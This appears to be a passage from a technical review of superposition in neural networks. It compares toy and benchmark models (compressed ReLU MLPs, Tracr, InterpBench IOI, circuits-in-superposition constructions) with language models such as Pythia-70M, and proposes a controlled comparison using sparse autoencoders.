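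Without superposition, the MLP could use one neuron for each of 50 ReLUs and ignore the other 50. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this on sparse inputs and treated all 100 inputs about equally. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used this network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, on the assumption that each ReLU would have its own mechanism for reading from the stream, spread over many neurons.

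The linear mixture that explains the network's advantage came from the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 with one another, so reading one input also picks up a little of every other active input. The target outputs don't include these errors, so the MLP can lower its loss by cancelling them. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues show that the training task is equivalent to teaching the MLP to output

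ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

Here I is the identity matrix and the columns of E are the random directions. The diagonal of M is zero, and each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the overlap between two directions.

Writing the task this way let them change the mixture without changing the ReLUs. Setting M to zero removed the network's advantage on sparse inputs, and two more tests supported the same explanation:

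- With random numbers in M, the loss fell as the numbers got larger, up to a typical size of about 0.03, and rose again beyond a certain point.
- When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued training it without the mixture, its loss immediately went back to 0.083. The mixture was therefore not just helping training to find a good way of computing the ReLUs.

They also built weights by hand from M alone. These beat the 0.083 baseline too, but by less than the trained network did. That baseline was not quite right, because it assumes targets without a mixture and so does not account for the way the network reduced its loss.

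### Why counting neurons isn't enough

Having fewer neurons than functions therefore does not prove that a network computes in superposition. The network may be doing part of a different task, as here, or using a shortcut that needs very few neurons.

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes such a shortcut. The task is to decide whether a first name and a last name belong to the same one of eight famous athletes. One solution uses superposition, with six neurons that each respond to four of the athletes. Each athlete activates a different set of three neurons, and the network outputs "famous" only if three neurons fire. With this design, 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

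The other solution needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no name appears twice. It gives each first name a different score and gives the matching last name the opposite score. "Babe" could be +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" is +2 and "Manning" is −2. The scores of a correct pair add up to zero, so neither neuron fires. "Peyton Ruth" adds up to +1, so one neuron fires and the network classifies the name as not famous. The network only checks whether a single number is zero, although it appears to have memorised many facts in two neurons, and neither neuron shows which athlete it recognised.

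A six-neuron network trained on the task used a mixture of the two methods. Its builders had expected only the first, so even the people who design a task may not know whether it requires superposition.

### A version that passes a stricter test

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a repaired version of the model with 100 ReLUs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target contains no mixture. The network still computed only 50 of the ReLUs when trained on the squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. On the fourth-power loss, the 50-ReLU solution scored about 28 times worse.

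The main measure is the standard deviation of the errors on the 100 functions divided by the average error, which shows how unevenly the error is spread. It would be 1 if half the functions had no error and the other half had equal errors. The network trained on squared error scored 0.999, and the one trained on the fourth power scored 0.031. An even spread doesn't prove superposition by itself, since the original model also treated all its inputs alike. The evidence is much stronger here because the target is clean and the loss is far below that of any known solution without superposition.

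They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output layer identifies the input by which neurons are active. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. The network outputs only about 81% of the correct value, because a smaller output leaks less into the other functions. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports a similar code in a network trained on a different task, identifying which inputs are active.

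A network built from hand-designed sets of neurons and three adjustable numbers had a loss only 12% higher than the trained network. Researchers could therefore construct such networks directly and choose how many functions share each neuron. So far, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have reported only networks with two functions per neuron (100 functions in 50 neurons and 1,000 in 500).

Borobia and colleagues also found that interference in their own small networks depended heavily on the loss. Under the best linear readout, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum when they used squared error, and almost exactly the minimum when they used the fourth power of the error. But random directions also come close to the minimum, so near-minimum interference doesn't by itself show that the networks had learned anything. Changing the loss makes superposition appear in the benchmark, but it doesn't explain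 why superposition would appear in a language model, because language models aren't trained on the fourth power of an error.

### Packing small circuits into one network

These networks have only one layer of neurons. In a deeper network, each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. Shi and colleagues review constructions that add layers to correct these errors. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) proposed a way to put many small networks inside a larger one, but its error calculations for networks with several layers were wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2: Now with Less Wrong Math* corrects them.

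In the corrected design, T small circuits with d neurons per layer share a large network with D neurons per layer. Each small neuron has copies on several large neurons, and corresponding neurons from any two circuits share at most one large neuron. Averaging over the copies recovers the small neuron's value with some interference. When z circuits are active at once, the typical error stays small only if zTd²/D² is small. The number of circuits can therefore grow at most with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially.

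The largest errors occur when active circuits leak into inactive ones, whose weights then pass the leak back in the next layer. These errors first appear in the second layer, so a single-layer toy model doesn't have them.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the design with hand-written weights and measures the interference. Each circuit has four neurons per layer. Two represent a switch that indicates whether the circuit is in use, and the other two represent a point that the circuit rotates by a fixed angle in every layer. The researchers put 557 of these circuits into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, with six copies of each circuit neuron. Each of the network's neurons therefore serves about 13 circuits, which makes it polysemantic by design.

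They measured the distance between the correct point and the one they read from the network. Always guessing the average position would give an error of 1.

| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which all 557 circuits beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | the first two |
| 2 | the first only |
| 3 | none |

The average circuit did better, beating guessing for three of the five rotations, or four if only one circuit was active. But the formula greatly underestimated the error in the later layers. For one active circuit, it gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, while the measured error was around 1 or more. The formula assumes that leaks are too weak to switch on neurons belonging to inactive circuits. Once a few of these neurons switched on, they added more noise, which switched on others.

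This leaves little room for superposition in small networks. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers says the design works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. With four neurons per circuit and 1,000 in the network, that allows fewer than 250 circuits, few enough for each to have its own four neurons. If the same limit holds for wider networks, one with 10,000 neurons could hold up to 25,000 circuits, or ten circuit neurons for every neuron in the network.

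Such a network would combine a known algorithm with a chosen amount of superposition. SIIT relies on training to mix the circuits, but this approach would not. The network would still be an MLP with hand-written weights, no attention and no residual stream. It is also unclear how much superposition to choose. Another of the researchers reports very early results from splitting up the weights of GPT-2 Small, where a layer rarely had more separate pieces of circuitry than neurons. If that holds up, a benchmark that computes two functions per neuron may already have more computation in superposition than GPT-2 Small does.

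## Do benchmark models match language models of similar size?

The few existing measurements suggest that benchmark models don't match language models of similar size. Compressed Tracr models never had more than one effective feature per dimension, while Bereska and colleagues report between 11 and 20 for one layer of Pythia-70M. But the networks had different widths, and the measurements used different SAEs on different parts of the networks. Nobody appears to have measured a benchmark model and a language model of the same width in the same way.

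### Effective features in Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues ran 20,000 passages through it, each cut to 512 characters, and applied SAEs that other researchers had trained on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. F was highest in the MLP outputs, lower in the residual stream and lowest in the attention outputs. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and then rose again. It peaked in MLP 1, the second MLP (numbering starts at 0).

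The paper gives two different values for this peak and doesn't explain the difference. A figure caption puts it at 10,000 effective features, or 20 per dimension. The main text says that about 21,000 latents fired in the same MLP and that F was 5,600, or 11 per dimension, but later it again describes the layer as reaching 20 times its width. Both per-dimension values are far above 1, so the conclusion that ψ exceeds 1 holds with either, but the gap between Pythia-70M and the Tracr models is uncertain by a factor of almost two.

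Both ratios divide by 512, the width of the MLP's output. Bereska and colleagues call these dimensions neurons, but the actual neurons are in the MLP's hidden layer, which is four times as wide. Gurnee and colleagues report about 12,000 neurons in Pythia-70M, which fits six MLPs with 2,048 neurons each. Dividing by 2,048 instead gives 2.7 to 4.9 effective features per neuron.

The distinction matters because ψ can exceed 1 at the output of an MLP that has no polysemantic neurons. If each of the 2,048 neurons represented exactly one feature and all were equally active, their output directions would still share 512 dimensions, so ψ would be 4. The measured values are well above 4. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so it can't represent more features than the neurons do. If the latents are real features, some of this MLP's neurons must therefore be polysemantic.

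The lower values for the residual stream show that F isn't a simple count. Each MLP adds its output to the stream, so the stream just after the MLP should contain nearly all of that output. A lower F there probably means that a few strong signals take up a larger share of the activation or that the SAE is worse, not that the features have disappeared.

The peak's location makes sense because MLP 1 is the first MLP that can respond to combinations of tokens, such as "social security". In Pythia models, attention and the MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so MLP 0 has access only to the current token. One of the highly polysemantic neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined is in MLP 1 of Pythia-70M, although they used an early release of the model.

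Gurnee and colleagues also explain why phrases are easy to represent in superposition. They distinguish two kinds of interference between overlapping features. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active and the network must detect both. Alternating interference occurs when only one is active and the network must not detect the other. Toy models tend to learn representations with alternating rather than simultaneous interference. Two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so phrases cause only alternating interference.

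The values of a variable in a Tracr program also exclude one another, but there are very few of them. Five tokens can form only 25 different pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 2.5 billion. Even if only a tiny fraction of those matter in real text, that is still far more than an MLP with 2,048 neurons could represent separately.

Many of Pythia-70M's effective features may also represent words rather than meanings. In SAEs for the larger Pythia-410M, Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 19% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words did not distinguish between the words' senses. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many latents had nearly the same proportion. ψ correctly counts such latents, since a word is also a feature. But these results suggest that a benchmark builder could narrow the gap considerably by using a larger vocabulary, without planting a more complicated algorithm.

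### Evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a sign of superposition in the weights. A neuron that detects one feature among many overlapping ones needs large input weights to magnify small differences between directions, and a large negative bias to cancel what the neighbouring features contribute. In the pentagon, a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 were enough. If 100 features shared the same circle, neighbouring directions would have a cosine of 0.998, and the neuron would need a squared length of about 507 and a bias of about −506.

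They multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias in all seven of their Pythia models, including Pythia-70M. Because the early layers stood out, they conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This agrees with the early peak in F. But the measure doesn't count features, and a neuron may also need a high threshold because it detects a single rare combination of inputs. The measure would be easy to calculate for the InterpBench networks, whose weights are public, but nobody appears to have published results.

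Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the matrix that turns a language model's final activations into scores for the next token. The matrix has one row per token, and each row has N numbers, where N is the width of the residual stream. They treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction, and calculated the cosine between every pair of rows in models from four families, including Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The average squared cosine was roughly 1/N, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

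They conclude that all these models are in strong superposition, meaning that the models represent every token despite having far more tokens than dimensions. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, Pythia-70M has nearly 100 tokens per dimension. This ratio follows from the model's design, and any network whose vocabulary is larger than its width must have overlapping rows unless most of them are zero.

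The size of the overlap adds little information. For 50,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.00193, and random directions give 0.00195. A value near 1/512 therefore shows that the rows use the whole space fairly evenly, but a random matrix would give almost the same value. Borobia and colleagues' comparison of trained and random directions supports the same conclusion.

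Rows with substantial length don't prove that a model represents every token well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the usual training loss for language models may favour nonzero rows. The model has to give a low score even to a token that almost never occurs, and it can do so with a long row that points away from the others. The rows also describe only the last step of the model, so they can't be used to check the number of features in MLP 1.

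Liu and colleagues' other argument is about how a model's loss depends on its width. In toy models with strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies. When they fitted the losses of the language models, the part that depended on width was inversely proportional to the width to the power of 0.91, close to the toy models' exponent of 1. But wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. This is some support for superposition in language models generally, but it doesn't measure how much any one of them has.

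### What counts as a similar size

Parameter count is a poor way to match models for this purpose. Each layer of Pythia-70M has about 12 × 512² weights, or 3.1 million, so its six layers have about 19 million. Most of the remaining 51 million are in two tables of token vectors, one for input tokens and one for scoring the next token. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore have very different widths if one had a larger vocabulary.

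Width is more relevant because it is the number of dimensions the features have to share. Depth matters too, since F changes so much between layers. The InterpBench IOI network has as many layers as Pythia-70M, but Gupta and colleagues gave it a residual stream of only 64 dimensions and MLPs with 256 neurons. Its layers contain about 0.3 million weights, 1/64 as many as Pythia-70M's.

Much narrower language models exist. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) describes models with roughly 1 million to 35 million parameters that learned to write simple children's stories. Some of these models are as wide as the IOI network.

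| Network | Width of the residual stream | Layers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed Tracr model | 45, compressed to about 12 | not reported | reversing up to five tokens |
| InterpBench IOI network | 64 | 6 | completing one kind of sentence |
| Narrowest models listed in *TinyStories* | 64 | 2, 8 or 12 | writing children's stories |
| Dense models in *Sparse Transformer* | 256 | 5 | writing children's stories |
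| Pythia-70M | 512 | 6 | predicting general text |

A model with a width of 64 can work as a language model, though a limited one. An eight-layer model of this width scored 6.14 for grammar on its stories, compared with 5.40 for GPT-2 small, which has 125 million parameters. A two-layer model of the same width scored 4.33. The eight-layer model is therefore a much closer match for the IOI network than Pythia-70M is.

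There seem to be no published measurements of superposition in these width-64 models, and extrapolating from Pythia-70M would be risky. Liu and colleagues explain that at most about N²/2 directions in N dimensions can all have the same small overlap with one another. In their toy models, the number of strongly represented features stayed close to this limit, and the rarer features overlapped more. The limit is about 131,000 for Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, which exceeds the number of tokens in its vocabulary, but only about 2,000 for 64 dimensions. In a width-64 language model with a vocabulary of many thousands, some tokens would therefore have to overlap heavily or go unrepresented. Its ψ could be higher or lower than Pythia-70M's.

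The closest measurement is of single neurons in the width-256 models from *Sparse Transformer*. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to decide which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Its decisions were right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary dense model with 1,024 neurons per MLP, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86.6% of the time for the main sparse model, which predicts text about equally well.

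Most neurons are hard to explain even in a language model half as wide as Pythia-70M and trained only on children's stories. Polysemanticity is a likely reason, although a poor explanation can have other causes. Making the dense MLP eight times as wide raised the score only to 66.7%, so a shortage of neurons is probably not the only cause. No one has published the same test for an InterpBench network.

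### The measurements side by side

| Measure | Compressed Tracr models | InterpBench IOI network | Dense TinyStories model, width 256 | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ, estimated with an SAE | at most 1 | not measured | not measured | 11 or 20 at its peak |
| Overlap of known feature directions | some, mainly between positions | not measured | features unknown | features unknown |
| Average squared cosine of output rows | not measured | not measured | not measured | roughly 1/512 |
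| Input weights times bias | not measured | not measured | not measured | early layers stand out |
| Accuracy of neuron explanations | not measured | not measured | 60.5% | not measured |
| Sparse probing | not measured | not measured | not measured | a neuron for French, and early neurons that respond to many phrases |

Only ψ has a value for both a benchmark model and a language model. The IOI column is empty, and a column for language models of width 64, the best match for the IOI model, would also be empty.

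### Why the gap in ψ is not a controlled result

The SAEs limited ψ to very different maximums for the Tracr models and Pythia-70M. Bereska and colleagues used 100 latents for the Tracr models, so ψ could not exceed 8.3 in 12 dimensions. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents, which allows a ψ of up to 64. Even if a compressed Tracr model had contained as much superposition as Pythia-70M, its SAE could not have shown it.

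These limits don't explain the results on their own, because both measured values are well below them. But a larger dictionary also gives an SAE more room to split features. Splitting alone could produce Pythia-70M's result only if the SAE divided every feature into 11 to 20 equally used parts. When Bricken and colleagues made a dictionary eight times larger, their single latent for base64 text became three. Splitting could therefore have raised ψ by a large factor, but it is less likely to have raised it from 1 to 11.

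The SAEs were also trained differently. Bereska and colleagues trained the Tracr SAEs themselves, with tied weights and λ = 0.1, while other researchers trained the Pythia SAEs using their own method. Bereska and colleagues measured the Tracr models in the residual stream after the last MLP, but the figure for Pythia-70M comes from the output of a single MLP and is the highest of any layer. A closer comparison would use Pythia-70M's residual stream, where they found fewer effective features.

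Giving both SAEs the same number of latents would not solve the problem. In the reversal task, there are 15 combinations of position and sequence length. At each position, the program needs to hold at most two tokens, the current one and the one that belongs there after reversal, so there are 25 possible combinations. The final layer can therefore have at most 15 × 25 = 375 different activation vectors, apart from small errors caused by compression. An SAE with 32,768 latents would have 87 for each vector and could memorise them all.

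The choice of inputs also affects F, because F depends on which latents fire in the sample. Bereska and colleagues gave Pythia-70M thousands of passages on different subjects. If they had given it only short lists of digits, most of its latents would never have fired, and F would have been much lower for the same network. Part of the gap between the models therefore comes from differences in their inputs.

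Still, a simple count without an SAE shows that at least some of the gap must be real. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, so it starts with 45 features if each axis counts as one. Even if compression to 12 dimensions kept all of them, there would be only 3.75 features per dimension. To reach the Pythia-70M estimate of 11, the model would have to fit all 45 features into four dimensions, and compression hasn't been shown to work at a width that small.

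By the same calculation, the IOI network, which has a 64-dimensional residual stream, would need between 700 and 1,280 equally used features to match Pythia-70M's features per dimension. A single task could supply that many only if the network had to tell apart hundreds of names or other words.

### How to make the comparison fair

A fair test would use networks of equal width and depth. The IOI network's 64 dimensions and six layers are a sensible choice, because researchers already use that network and because features are more likely to overlap in a narrow one. The test would need at least five kinds of network:

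| Network | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The IOI network with its planted circuit | the benchmark under test |
| A network with ordinary training on the same task | shows the effect of planting the circuit |
| A language model trained on children's stories | the network that the benchmark is meant to resemble |
| Randomly initialised copies of these networks | show how much of F comes from the inputs and architecture |
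| A language model with known superposition | shows whether the SAE gives the right answer |

The training would take a modest amount of compute. Gupta and colleagues report that most of their networks took between one and eight hours to train on one processor, and the models in *TinyStories* took at most 30 hours.

All the networks should have the same training settings where possible, especially weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights a little at every training step. Liu and colleagues could control superposition in toy models by changing weight decay alone. With the usual positive weight decay, the models represented about as many features as they had dimensions. They represented nearly all the features when weight decay was negative, which pushed the feature vectors towards a length of 1. If the IOI network and its control had different weight decay, that might explain a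 difference in ψ between them, rather than the planted circuit.

The random copies are needed because an SAE can find structure in a network that has learned nothing. If a trained language model had a ψ of 12 and its random copy had a ψ of 10, most of the apparent superposition would come from the text and the architecture.

*Sparse Transformer* offers a design for the network with known superposition. Its main language model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only eight can be active on any token. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so each MLP has 32 known output vectors per dimension. A version with 64 dimensions and 2,048 neurons would have the same ratio. Researchers could calculate F directly from the neurons' activations, multiplied by the lengths of their output vectors, and check whether an SAE gives the same value. An uncompressed Tracr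 model, whose features are all perpendicular, would be a useful check on a network without superposition.

An SAE could easily fail this check. *Sparse Transformer* trained one on the output of a sparse MLP, with exactly the right number of latents and the right number active at once. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a neuron's true output vector and the closest SAE direction was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match and random directions would give about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input alone, reached 0.709. An SAE with such inaccurate directions might still estimate F well, since F depends only on how the activation is divided among the latents, but nobody has tested this.

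The SAEs for every network should have the same number of latents per dimension and use activations rescaled in the same way. Researchers should repeat the measurement with several dictionary sizes and random starting points. It would be better to adjust λ until every SAE leaves the same proportion of the variance unexplained, and to publish F at several levels of error. A single λ could leave 1% unexplained in the IOI network and 20% in the language model, and many weak features could be hidden in that 20%. Researchers should also put the reconstructed activations back into each network and report how much worse it performs, since a small error can still remove something the network needs.

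The language model should process both ordinary stories and the IOI sentences, with a separate SAE for each, to distinguish the effect of the inputs from the effect of training. If the language model's ψ on the IOI sentences were close to that of the IOI control, the gap on ordinary text would come mainly from the variety of the text. If it stayed much higher, training on varied text would have changed how the network represents even these simple sentences.

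The result on the IOI sentences may be more relevant to methods that find circuits, because researchers usually apply those methods to prompts of a single kind. The result on ordinary stories matters more for SAEs, which researchers train on all kinds of text. The IOI network could be a good substitute for a language model in one of these uses and a poor one in the other.
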